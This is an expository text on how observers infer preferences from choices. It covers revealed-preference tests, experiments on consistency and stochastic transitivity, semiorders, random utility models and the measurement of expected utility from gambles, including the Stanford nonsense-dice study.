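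Suppose bread and apples both cost 1 dollar and the shopper spends all of her 6 dollars. Her first basket, four loaves and two apples, would cost exactly 6 dollars, so any other basket she buys is revealed preferred to it. Buying three loaves and three apples would create a cycle, because that basket would have cost only 9 dollars in the first week, when she spent 10. So would buying any other basket with fewer than four loaves. If her tastes haven't changed, she will buy between four and six loaves, but her record doesn't narrow the range further. With only 4 dollars, she couldn't afford either of her earlier baskets, so her record wouldn't rule out any choice.

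More choices generally narrow the range. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, ask when it shrinks to a single ranking. They study choices between pairs of options rather than purchases from budgets. Besides a technical condition on the set of options, they require three things:

- The options offered must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the observer must eventually offer every pair of them.
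- The preferences he considers must be locally strict. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, there must be options close to *x* and *y* for which the preference is strict. This rules out whole regions of indifference.
- The set of preferences he considers must be closed, so that a sequence of candidate rankings can't converge to one outside the set.

Under these conditions, the observer can pick any ranking that fits the choices so far, and his picks will converge to one ranking as the data grow. If the agent is choosing by a ranking in the set, his picks will converge to hers.

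An example from Chambers and colleagues shows why the third condition matters. Suppose a coffee drinker likes more sugar better, up to one spoonful, and the observer offers her many different amounts but never unsweetened coffee. He could hypothesise that she likes unsweetened coffee as much as a full spoonful, and that her liking falls steeply to its lowest point at a tiny pinch, then rises. This fits every choice if the pinch is smaller than any amount he has offered. When he offers a smaller amount, he can move the lowest point closer to zero. His hypotheses converge to a false ranking, on which she is indifferent between unsweetened coffee and any amount of sugar. Each hypothesis is locally strict, but the ranking they approach is not, so the set he is drawing from isn't closed. Assuming from the start that she always likes more sugar better would exclude these hypotheses.

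Chambers and colleagues also allow for mistakes. If the pairs are drawn at random, exact ties almost never come up, and the agent is more likely than not to choose the option she prefers, then the ranking that contradicts the fewest of her choices converges to her true ranking. The observer doesn't need to know how often she errs. For purchases from budgets, they cite an earlier convergence result by Andreu Mas-Colell, which adds a condition on how purchases respond to income. All these results apply as the data grow without limit, so a shopper's actual receipts will normally leave a range of possible rankings.

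### Tests that are too easy to pass

Some records pass the test only because no choices could have failed it. Suppose prices stay fixed while a shopper's income rises each year, and she spends all of it. In any year she can afford the bundles she bought earlier but not the ones she will buy later, so her choices cannot form a cycle, even if she picks goods at random.

In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed comparing real shoppers with simulated ones who choose at random from the same budgets. The share of random shoppers who fail the test measures its power. In the two-day example, the random shopper is equally likely to pick any point on each budget line. She commits a violation only if her choices on both days fall in the third of the line nearest the more expensive good, because only those bundles were affordable on the other day. This happens one time in nine. Passing the test on these two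 budgets is therefore weak evidence of a stable ranking, since eight in nine random shoppers also pass, but a failure is still a genuine violation.

The test has more power when more budgets cross one another. Household receipts rarely provide such budgets because prices often move together, but researchers can create them in an experiment.

### An experiment with Dutch households

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known large experiment. The participants were 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account by choosing a place on a line on the screen. The computer drew the line's slope at random, and the slope worked like a pair of prices, setting how many points the participant gave up in one account to add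 a point to the other. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal chance, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it chose one round at random and paid the participant a quarter of a euro for each point earned in it.

The average efficiency score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove a participant's violations. Only 269 people, or 22.8 percent, had no violations, while 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian had suggested. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 random choosers. All of them violated GARP, and their average score was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 percent of the simulated ones. So most people's choices weren't random, but for more than three-quarters of participants, no single ranking of the allocations fits every choice.

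Scores varied a good deal between groups:

| Group | Average efficiency score |
|---|---|
| Aged 16–34 | 0.920 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.843 |
| Low education | 0.863 |
| High education | 0.899 |
| Household income under €2,500 a month | 0.856 |
| Household income of €5,000 a month or more | 0.901 |
| Random choosers | 0.659 |

Women scored about 2.4 percentage points lower than men on consistency when Choi and colleagues held the other characteristics constant. Scores varied much more within each group than between groups, so a person's age or income is a weak predictor of how consistent they will be.

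The result that attracted most attention was a link between these scores and wealth. The researchers scored the person who handled each household's finances, and households where that person scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family structure. The estimate barely changed when they added earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. They take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. That is plausible, but the main estimate rests on 517 households and is fairly imprecise, and people with more money to manage may also get more practice at choices like these.

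Consistent choices can also be poor ones. A participant who always put everything in the blue account would score a perfect 1, although in many rounds the red account offered more points at the same odds. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added to each person's record a copy with the accounts swapped. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, someone who cared only about the possible payoffs and their odds should have been consistent across the combined record too. The average score fell to 0.733 on the combined records.

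Later experiments have continued to find violations. Dziewulski and colleagues list several such studies, including *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites* (Cappelen, Kariv, Sørensen and Tungodden, 2023).

### What a failure can mean

A violation of GARP shows that no single non-satiated ranking of the bundles, as the observer has described them, fits every purchase. It doesn't show why. The shopper's tastes may have changed, she may have made a mistake, or the observer may have left out something she cares about. With enough purchases, these leave different traces:

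| Explanation | What the observer should find |
|---|---|
| Her tastes changed at some point | Her purchases before that date pass, and so do those after it |
| She makes occasional mistakes | Removing a few scattered purchases clears the record |
| The options were wrongly described | Her purchases pass once he separates them by the missing feature |

The two-day record is too short to rule out other explanations for her choices. She may have stopped liking one good overnight, or misread a price label. She bought more of the more expensive good each day, so she may have taken a high price as a sign of quality, in which case the same good was a different option to her on each day. She may also have had some of the cheaper good left at home, and her receipts don't show what she consumed.

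Splitting a record makes the test easier to pass, because each part contains fewer choices. If her purchases pass once the observer separates weekdays from weekends, he should check whether they also pass when he divides them at random into groups of the same sizes. If they usually do, the first result is no evidence that her preferences differ at weekends. People's choices also vary by chance from one occasion to the next without any change of taste, and this can produce cycles too.

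Choi and colleagues add that some people handle hard problems by following a simple rule. The rule may cause violations, but it may also keep their choices perfectly consistent, in which case the ranking that fits those choices may not be their own. For example, a participant who splits her points equally every round to avoid thinking about it makes the same choices as one who can't bear risk.

A shopper can violate GARP even while maximising an ordinary utility function, if the goods come only in whole units. Suppose she has 3 dollars, and a red pen costs 3 dollars and a blue one 2. She buys the red pen. The next day the prices are swapped, and she buys the blue one. Her choices violate GARP because each day she passed over a cheaper pen. But she could afford only one pen each day, and if she likes both colours equally and has no use for the change, she maximised her utility both times.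 If she could spend the change on something divisible that she wants, she would have bought the cheaper pen. Dziewulski and colleagues, who give the example in terms of two unnamed goods, report that the problem then disappears, even if the observer never sees her spend the change.

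## Choices that vary and options the agent cannot tell apart

People offered the same two options twice often choose differently, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. An observer who can repeat an offer many times can therefore learn how often the agent takes each option, which a single choice cannot show.

### Asking the same question again

In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, used this variation in an early experiment. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen received a dollar at the start of each session and repeatedly decided whether to accept gambles on a roll of five dice. Losing cost them 5 cents, and the prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to 5.07 dollars.

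Woodford (2019), in *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice*, redraws one participant's results from Mosteller and Nogee's experiment, for a gamble which he describes as paying 5 cents for an even chance of a prize. The participant refused the smallest prizes and accepted the largest. In between, the share of offers he accepted rose gradually with the size of the prize. Mosteller and Nogee called him indifferent at the prize he would accept half the time. They could find such a prize for every participant except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic.

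This procedure assumes that, over many repetitions under identical conditions, a person takes the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) calls this assumption the Fechner postulate. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) pointed out that almost every choice was between gambling and sitting out, so the halfway point also depended on how much each man enjoyed gambling.

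In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked participants to make the same 100 choices between two options on two separate occasions. In experiments that repeat questions about gambles, people commonly reverse between a fifth and a third of their choices. In a 1989 experiment by Colin Camerer, they reversed just under a third.

Suppose someone is offered the same pairs of options twice and reverses a quarter of her choices. If she takes her favourite from each pair with probability *p*, independently each time, she reverses a choice with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 25 percent when *p* is about 85 percent. She would reverse just as many if she always chose the same option in half the pairs and chose at random in the rest. To distinguish these explanations, the observer has to offer each pair at least three times, and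 the person choosing may start to remember her answers.

### Wagers that nobody saw twice

In the pilot study for *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958), participants nearly always repeated their earlier choice between two wagers, and their remarks suggested that they remembered it. So in the main experiment Davidson and Marschak never offered anyone the same pair twice, and looked for patterns across different pairs instead.

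Write *P*(*a*, *b*) for the probability that someone who must choose between *a* and *b* takes *a*. Davidson and Marschak tested two conditions:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if *P*(*a*, *b*) and *P*(*b*, *c*) are both at least 1/2, then so is *P*(*a*, *c*).
- Strong stochastic transitivity: in that case, *P*(*a*, *c*) is also at least as large as each of the other two.

The strong condition follows if choice rates depend on gaps in utility, because the gap between *a* and *c* is the sum of the other two.

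Seventeen students from an elementary logic class at Stanford each made 319 choices between wagers on small sums of money, over three sessions. The choices included 76 triples, in which each of three wagers was paired with the other two. Someone choosing at random would make circular choices (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in 25 percent of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The students did so in 10.4 percent. Davidson and Marschak calculated an expected rate of 13.75 percent if strong transitivity held and 18.75 percent if only weak transitivity did. The result favours the strong condition, although both calculations arbitrarily assume that all the combinations of probabilities allowed by a condition are equally common.

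Another 76 triples tested whether the students compared differences in utility consistently, and 10.7 percent of these were circular. Across both sets, the rate was 20.3 percent when the average payoffs of the wagers differed by no more than half a cent in every pair, and 9.3 percent otherwise, as one would expect if most circles came from near ties. The rate also fell from 13.4 percent in the first session to 7.4 percent in the third, so the students may have been learning to choose consistently.

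None of the students followed a rule throughout that would have avoided circles without any weighing up, such as always taking the wager with the wider spread of outcomes. Davidson and Marschak also looked at the triples in which the first two choices left a circle possible. Predicting that the student would avoid the circle on the third choice was right 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for predicting that she would take the higher average payoff and 69.0 percent for predicting from her general taste for wide or narrow spreads.

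### Four hundred and one cups of coffee

Near ties can make indifference intransitive, even for someone whose preferences never change. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce imagined a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. She has a row of 401 cups. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each cup after that contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes' weight. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, she would be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

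Luce proposed a weaker kind of ranking, the semiorder, for cases like this. With finitely many options, a semiorder is any pattern of strict preference that fits a utility function *u* and a fixed threshold δ, so that she prefers *x* to *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + δ. Her strict preferences are still transitive, while her indifference need not be. Without mentioning numbers, one can define a semiorder by three conditions:

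- She never prefers an option to itself.
- If she prefers *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, then she prefers *w* to *z* or *y* to *x*.
- If she prefers *w* to *x* and *x* to *y*, then for any other option *z* she prefers *w* to *z* or *z* to *y*.

The last condition holds because *w* and *y* are more than two thresholds apart, so *z* can't be within one threshold of both.

An observer can use a semiorder to rank cups that the agent can't tell apart. Suppose she can't tell the first cup from the second, but she prefers the first to the thirtieth and is indifferent between the second and the thirtieth. The first cup must then have a higher utility than the second.

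Real perception has no sharp threshold. Woodford reproduces an experiment by Krueger in which people glanced at two arrays of typed Xs and said which had more. Their accuracy rose gradually with the size of the difference. Moving the share of "more" answers from 50 percent to either 75 or 25 percent took an average change of 3.1 Xs when the first array had 25, 11.7 when it had 100 and 32.3 when it had 400. So a single δ for every quantity is only an approximation, and neighbouring cups may be very slightly distinguishable. If she took the less sweet of two neighbours 50.5 percent of the time, the observer would need nearly 40,000 trials to be reasonably sure that she wasn't choosing by chance.

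Davidson and Suppes may have encountered this in 1955, when they tried to measure how much seven music students wanted various classical records. The students made so many intransitive choices that it was hard even to rank the records by each student's preference. Moscati thinks this was probably because most of the students found the records too similar.

### Indifferent, unable to tell, or undecided

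An agent who takes each of two options half the time may value them equally, or she may be unable to tell them apart. She may also have no settled view of how they compare, as can happen with two very different jobs. Two tests help to separate these:

| | Asked to say which option is which, with a reward for being right | Offered a small bonus with one option |
|---|---|---|
| She values them equally | Answers correctly | Takes the option with the bonus |
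| She can't tell them apart | Guesses | Takes the option with the bonus |
| She has no settled comparison | Answers correctly | May still take either |

The observer should score the first test by comparing correct reports with false alarms, because a person who calls every cup "the sweeter one" will be right about all the sweeter cups even if they can't taste the difference. Woodford describes an experiment in which a listener had to say whether a tone had sounded amid static. When tones became more frequent, or the reward for detecting them rose, the listener reported a tone more often, whether or not there was one. This could happen without any change in the listener's hearing.

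Joseph Raz, Ruth Chang and other philosophers have used the second test to argue that, for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equally good. Suppose someone can't decide between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo. If she valued them exactly equally, another 50 euros a year in Lisbon should make her choose Lisbon, so if she still can't decide, she didn't value them equally.

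That argument is weaker if choices vary by chance. If her estimate of each job's value shifts by thousands of euros from day to day, a 50-euro bonus will hardly change how often she picks Lisbon. The observer can raise the bonus in steps. If her valuations are merely noisy, she should pick Lisbon slightly more often at each step, but if she has no settled comparison between the jobs, there may be a range of bonuses that make no difference. In practice, he would need to observe a great many choices to distinguish a small effect from none.

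He can also let her decline to choose. Davidson and Marschak did not allow this, and all their students chose every time, so an undecided student would have looked like any other. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, allowed it at an expected cost. They showed each of 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback, to test whether people were learning to follow a strict ranking or were indifferent between some lotteries. People's choices from the same menu should vary less in later rounds if they are learning, but need not if they are indifferent.

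### From choice rates to gaps in utility

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a model for judgements of quantities such as weight or brightness. Each stimulus *x* produces an impression in the observer's mind, drawn from a normal distribution with mean *m*(*x*) and standard deviation ν. He judges *y* to be greater than *x* when its impression is stronger. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2 ν, so

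*P*("*y* is greater") = Φ((*m*(*y*) − *m*(*x*)) / (√2 ν)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

A random utility model applies the same idea to choice. On each occasion, option *x* has the value *u*(*x*) + ε, where *u*(*x*) is fixed and ε is a fresh random draw, and the agent takes the option with the highest value. Normal noise gives a probit model, which for two options has the same form as Thurstone's. If the noise instead follows a skewed distribution named after Emil Gumbel, the result is the logit model, which has a simpler formula:

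*P*(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))/*s*)).

Here *s* sets the size of the noise. The observer can run the formula backwards to turn a choice rate into a gap measured in units of *s*:

| True choice rate | Gap in the logit model (units of *s*) | Gap in Thurstone's model (units of √2 ν) | Chance of 20 choices out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.2% |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.18 | 8% |
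| 98% | 3.9 | 2.05 | 67% |
| 99.5% | 5.3 | 2.58 | 90% |

In both models, the gap roughly doubles as the choice rate rises from 73 to 88 percent. The models disagree more at the highest rates, where going from 98 to 99.5 percent increases the gap by 36 percent in the logit model but only about 25 percent in Thurstone's. A more serious difficulty, shown in the last column, is that an agent with either of the two highest rates will often choose the same option 20 times out of 20. An observer who sees this can tell that the gap is large, but not how large.

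Davidson and Marschak noticed an extreme form of this problem. Almost everyone will always take 6 cents over 5, and thousands of dollars over nothing. If equal choice rates meant equal gaps in utility, the extra cent would add as much utility as the thousands of dollars. They therefore applied the theory only where choice rates lie strictly between 0 and 1.

An observer can still measure a large gap by dividing it into smaller ones. Suppose someone chooses coffee over cocoa 88 percent of the time, and cocoa over tea 88 percent. Each gap is about 2 in the logit model, so the gap between coffee and tea should be about 4, and she should choose coffee over tea about 98 percent of the time. If she chooses coffee only 90 percent of the time, the model is wrong for her.

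We can measure these gaps only relative to the noise. Doubling every utility and also doubling *s* leaves every choice rate the same, so no number of choices can distinguish strong desires with a lot of noise from weak desires with little. This matters when comparing people, or the same person at different times. Suppose she takes coffee over tea 88 percent of the time in the morning and 73 percent in the evening. She may care half as much about the difference in the evening, or she may be tired and choosing twice as noisily. Her choices among other drinks can help distinguish these explanations. Extra noise should shrink all the gaps in the same proportion, while a weaker taste for coffee should affect only the pairs that include it.

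The logit model handles options the agent can't tell apart badly. When there are more than two options, it gives each a share of choices proportional to e^(*u*/*s*). Suppose someone chooses coffee and tea equally often, and we put a second, identical jar of coffee on the shelf. The model now predicts that she will choose each jar a third of the time, and so drink coffee two-thirds of the time, just because there are two jars. Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, with an example about recordings of music. The error arises because the model draws separate noise for each jar, when her liking for coffee on a given morning applies to both.

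The source of the noise also matters. Woodford notes that economists often treat it as variation in taste, so that the agent gets what she most wants every time. When people judge which of two objects is heavier, the noise has to be error, because one object really is heavier, and he suspects that much of the variation in choice is error too. The same formula can describe both kinds of noise, but if the noise is error, the agent sometimes fails to get what she wants.

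Noise at an earlier stage can also look like a preference. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022) presents Khaw and colleagues' model of someone who wants the most money on average but has only a noisy sense of each amount. She sensibly adjusts each impression towards the amounts she expects to see, which makes a prize and its price seem closer together than they are. With the values fitted to Mosteller and Nogee's data, she would pay 5 cents for an even chance of a prize half the time when the prize was about 10.5 cents, although the bet is already fair at 10 cents. An observer who assumed that a 10.5-cent prize made the bet worth exactly 5 cents to her would mistake her difficulty in telling amounts apart for a dislike of risk.

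### Fast and slow choices

An agent can choose one option more often and still value the other more on average. Suppose that on six mornings in ten she likes tea better than coffee by 1 unit, and on the other four she likes coffee better by 3. She chooses tea 60 percent of the time, but on average she values coffee more by 0.6 units. Thurstone's model and the logit model exclude such cases because both assume that the noise in the difference between two options is symmetric. Choices between the two drinks can't show whether the noise is in fact symmetric.

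In 2021 the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed that response times can help. They assume that people decide faster when the difference they feel at that moment is larger. Suppose that by any given time the agent is at least as likely to have chosen *x* as *y*. Then feelings above any given strength favour *x* at least as often as *y*, so the average can't favour *y*. In the tea example, neither drink meets this condition. She chooses coffee quickly and tea slowly, so coffee is ahead at short time limits and tea at long ones. The observer should therefore draw no conclusion about which drink she prefers, even though she chooses tea 60 percent of the time.

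Response times also help when she chooses the same option every time. Suppose she is offered coffee or tea 20 times and coffee or water 20 times, and always takes coffee, but typically decides faster when the alternative is water. If the noise is symmetric, and speed increases with the difference in value in the same way for both pairs, then the difference between coffee and water is larger, so she prefers tea to water even though she was never offered that choice.

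The assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences is the weak point. People also take longer when a label is hard to read or when they are being careful, and someone who reaches for the coffee jar out of habit will be quick even if she hardly cares. The observer can reduce these problems by swapping the options' positions and keeping the rest of the display the same, but he can't easily rule out habit.

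### Preferences that run in a circle

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported an experiment designed to produce intransitive choices. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chances of winning as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, while the prizes were clear. He expected people to choose by the prize when the chances looked alike and by the chances when they clearly differed. Someone who chooses this way takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d* and *d* over *e*, but then takes *e* over *a*. Her limited ability to tell apart one feature of the gambles, the chance of winning, produces a cycle of strict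 preferences, which a semiorder on whole gambles would not allow.

He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose this way, and offered them each pair 20 times over several weeks. Most of them showed the predicted pattern, and Tversky concluded that they violated weak stochastic transitivity. This selection is reasonable for showing that such people exist, but it makes the experiment weak evidence of how common they are.

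Later researchers doubted even that the eight had intransitive preferences. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation for only one of them. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober went further in 2011, arguing that even a real violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show intransitive preferences. Suppose someone's ranking changes from day to day, and she spends a third of her days with each of these:

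*a* > *b* > *c*, *b* > *c* > *a*, *c* > *a* > *b*.

An agent whose ranking changes from day to day can choose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* two-thirds of the time each, even though her ranking is transitive every day. No logit or Thurstone model with fixed utilities can produce these cyclic rates, because in those models the option with the higher utility is chosen more than half the time.

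Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested for something weaker, whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed rates. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a circle, so for any three options

*P*(*a*, *b*) + *P*(*b*, *c*) + *P*(*c*, *a*) ≤ 2.

Three rates of 80 percent would add up to 2.4, which would rule out every mixture. With up to five options, the observer only has to check inequalities of this form. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the evidence for intransitive preferences was compatible with such mixtures.

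An agent could easily pass their test without ever having a transitive ranking, though. If her preferences ran in a circle on half her days and in the reverse direction on the others, she would choose each option half the time from every pair. Tversky's explanation also didn't depend on choice rates alone, since he had predicted the direction of the circle from what people could see on the disc. Regenwetter and colleagues make a good case that circular choice rates don't prove circular preferences, but their result doesn't show that Tversky's participants had transitive ones.

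An observer could learn more by looking at each day's choices separately instead of averaging across days. If he offers all the pairs in quick succession each day, someone whose ranking changes between days should make mostly transitive choices within each day. Someone who compares gambles in the way Tversky described should repeat the same circle every day.

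## Measuring how strongly one thing is preferred to another

An observer can estimate gaps in utility from how often an agent chooses differently between the same options, but not if the agent always makes the same choice. If someone always takes coffee over tea and tea over water, utilities of 100, 99 and 1 for the three drinks fit her choices as well as 100, 2 and 1.

A gamble can distinguish these cases. Suppose the observer offers her either a cup of tea or a coin toss that gets her coffee on heads and water on tails. On both sets of numbers, the toss is worth 50.5 on average. If tea is worth 99 to her, she should take the tea, and if it is worth 2, she should toss the coin. He can then vary the odds of getting coffee until she doesn't mind whether she gets the tea or the gamble, and use those odds to work out how large the gap between coffee and tea is compared with the gap between tea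 and water.

### Utility from gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built a theory on this idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Quiggin notes in *Expected utility* (2002) that their timing was odd, because economists had only just given up on measuring utility.

The theory is about lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability. Write *pL* + (1 − *p*)*M* for a lottery that yields *L* with probability *p* and *M* otherwise, where *L* and *M* may themselves be lotteries. In their usual modern form, the axioms are:

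- Completeness and transitivity, the same two conditions as for a ranking of drinks, now applied to lotteries.
- Continuity: if she prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, some probability *p* makes her indifferent between *M* and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N*.
- Independence: she prefers *L* to *M* exactly when she prefers *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* to *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*, for any *N* and any *p* above 0.

If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Any other function that represents her preferences in this way has the form α*u* + β, with α greater than 0. The zero and unit of the utility scale are therefore arbitrary, but the ratio of any two differences in utility is fixed.

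The observer can construct *u* for a finite list of outcomes by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is as good to the agent as a lottery with some chance of the best outcome and the worst otherwise. That chance is the outcome's utility. By independence, the observer can replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent chance of the best outcome. This reduces the whole lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers whichever lottery gives her the larger chance.

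Suppose an agent prefers a concert to dinner with friends, and dinner to staying at home. She is indifferent between dinner and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the concert and a 30 percent chance of staying at home. If the concert scores 1 and home scores 0, dinner scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The gap between home and dinner is about 2.3 times the gap between dinner and the concert.

This calculation assumes that she weighs outcomes by their stated odds. If she treats a 70 percent chance as 60 percent, the same answer gives dinner a score of 0.6, and the first gap is only 1.5 times the second.

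One answer can't test the theory, because any answer produces a score. The observer needs a second gamble whose result she can predict from the first. If dinner scores 0.7, an even chance of dinner or home scores 0.35, so the agent should be indifferent between that gamble and a 35 percent chance of the concert. If the agent demands 45 percent, no single score for dinner fits both answers. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed tests of this kind in 1948, according to Moscati.

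People do fail such tests. In the best-known case, the French economist Maurice Allais asked people in the early 1950s to choose between one million for certain and a lottery with a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million but also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and five million has a utility of 1, the first choice requires one million to have a utility above 10/11, and the second requires it to be below 10/11. The utility an observer infers for such a person therefore depends on which gambles the observer uses.

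### An experiment with nonsense dice

By the early 1950s, psychologists had evidence that bettors distort even simple odds. As Moscati explains, an experimenter who knows neither a participant's utilities nor how likely outcomes seem to him can't calculate one without the other. In 1954, Davidson and colleagues, two philosophers and a psychologist at Stanford, got round this by looking for an event that people treated as exactly as likely to happen as not.

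They recruited 19 male students who had signed up for odd jobs at a dollar an hour. Each student could gamble with two hours' pay instead of stapling papers, and if he lost all of it early, he would have to staple for nothing until the time was up. (The researchers had privately promised the employment office that nobody would average less than his normal pay.)

To test whether a student thought an event was as likely to happen as not, the researchers offered him a bet that paid one amount if the event happened and another if it didn't, and then the same bet with the amounts swapped. He would be indifferent to the swap only if he thought both outcomes equally likely, since otherwise he would want the larger amount on the likelier one. Tossed coins failed the test, as did odd and even numbers on an ordinary die, because most people in the pilot studies favoured one side. The researchers then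 had dice made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. All 19 students passed with these dice, because a difference of one cent was enough to decide which side they took. The researchers rotated three such dice with different syllables, since a run of the same result had made people expect a change.

With an even event, the probabilities cancel out. If a student is indifferent between a bet that pays *x* or *y* and one that pays *v* or *w*, then *u*(*x*) + *u*(*y*) = *u*(*v*) + *u*(*w*). The researchers gave a loss of 4 cents a utility of −1 and a gain of 6 cents a utility of 1. They then found four more amounts, each from the ones before:

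1. An amount *c* such that an even chance of +6 or *c* is as good as losing 4 cents for certain. Then 1 + *u*(*c*) = −2, so *u*(*c*) = −3.
2. An amount *d* such that *d* or *c* is as good as +6 or −4. Then *u*(*d*) = 3.
3. An amount *f* such that *d* or *f* is as good as +6 or *c*. Then *u*(*f*) = −5.
4. An amount *g* such that *g* or *f* is as good as +6 or −4. Then *u*(*g*) = 5.

The students always had to pick a bet, so the researchers looked for the amount, to the cent, at which each student switched bets. In their illustration, a student chooses between a bet that could win him 6 cents or lose him 11 and a bet that could win him 12 cents or lose him some larger amount. He takes the second bet when the larger loss is 16 or 17 cents and the first when it is 18 or 20, so he switches between 17 and 18. In this part of the experiment, nobody rolled the dice until the student had made all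 his choices, because wins and losses in the pilots had affected people's later bets.

These steps would assign numbers to almost anyone, so four further comparisons tested the theory. For example, +6 or *f* should be as good as −4 or *c*, since each pair adds up to −4. Fifteen of the 19 students passed every check. Of the four who failed, two disliked gambling with their pay and two were very tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically.

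Here are the results for two of the students who passed, in cents, beside the amounts for someone who cares only about average winnings:

| Utility | Average winnings only | Student 1 | Student 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −24 | −18 to −15 | −35 to −29 |
| −3 | −14 | −11 to −10 | −12 to −11 |
| −1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 11 to 12 | 16 to 18 |
| 5 | 26 | 14 to 18 | 43 to 50 |

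The rows are equally spaced in utility. For Student 1, going from a gain of 6 cents to one of 11 or 12 was worth as much as going from a loss of 4 to a gain of 6, so he valued small wins highly. His curve predicted choices that average winnings did not. He chose between a bet with even chances of winning 11 or 6 cents and a riskier bet with even chances of losing 4 cents or winning a larger prize. If he had cared only about average winnings, he would have switched to the riskier bet once the prize passed 21 cents, but he switched somewhere between 14 and 18. Only three of the 15 students had curves consistent with caring about average winnings alone.

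The researchers measured eight students again, days or weeks later. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the new range for an amount overlapped the old one. They concluded that, under controlled conditions, some people choose among risky options as if maximising expected utility, and that an observer can measure those people's utilities up to an arbitrary zero and unit.

That is a modest claim, and the evidence supports it fairly well. The repeat measurements are especially persuasive, since three students reproduced their earlier results exactly without any hint of what they were. The checks are a weaker test than they look. When the first one failed, as it did for about a third of the students, the researchers attributed this to a taste or distaste for gambling, moved *c* by a cent and tried again. Errors also built up from one amount to the next, so for one student the researchers could place the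 loss with a utility of −5 only between 7 and 18 cents. They didn't calculate how often a careless chooser would have passed the checks.

Davidson and colleagues also acknowledged that their method needs many options that differ by small steps, because it finds amounts that are equally spaced in utility. Sums of money meet this requirement, but concerts and dinners don't. Moscati reports that economists who admired the experiment doubted that its results would extend to larger sums.

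### Intensity or taste for risk

Suppose two people both give dinner a score of 0.7. Compared with staying at home, one wants dinner 70 percent as much as the concert and is indifferent to risk. The other wants dinner only half as much as the concert, but she dislikes uncertainty, so she won't give up a certain dinner for an even chance of the concert. They make the same choices among these gambles, so it is unclear whether the score measures desire.

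Many economists have said that utility drawn from gambles doesn't measure strength of desire, or at least not desire alone. Quiggin cites Savage's warning against confusing it with utility that has nothing to do with risk, and adds that most of the theory's advocates denied that its numbers had any moral significance. *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* states formally that if a separate measure of the intensity of preference exists, the utility from gambles is an increasing function *F* of it. For the second person, *F*(0.5) = 0.7, and choices among gambles reveal the 0.7 but not *F*.

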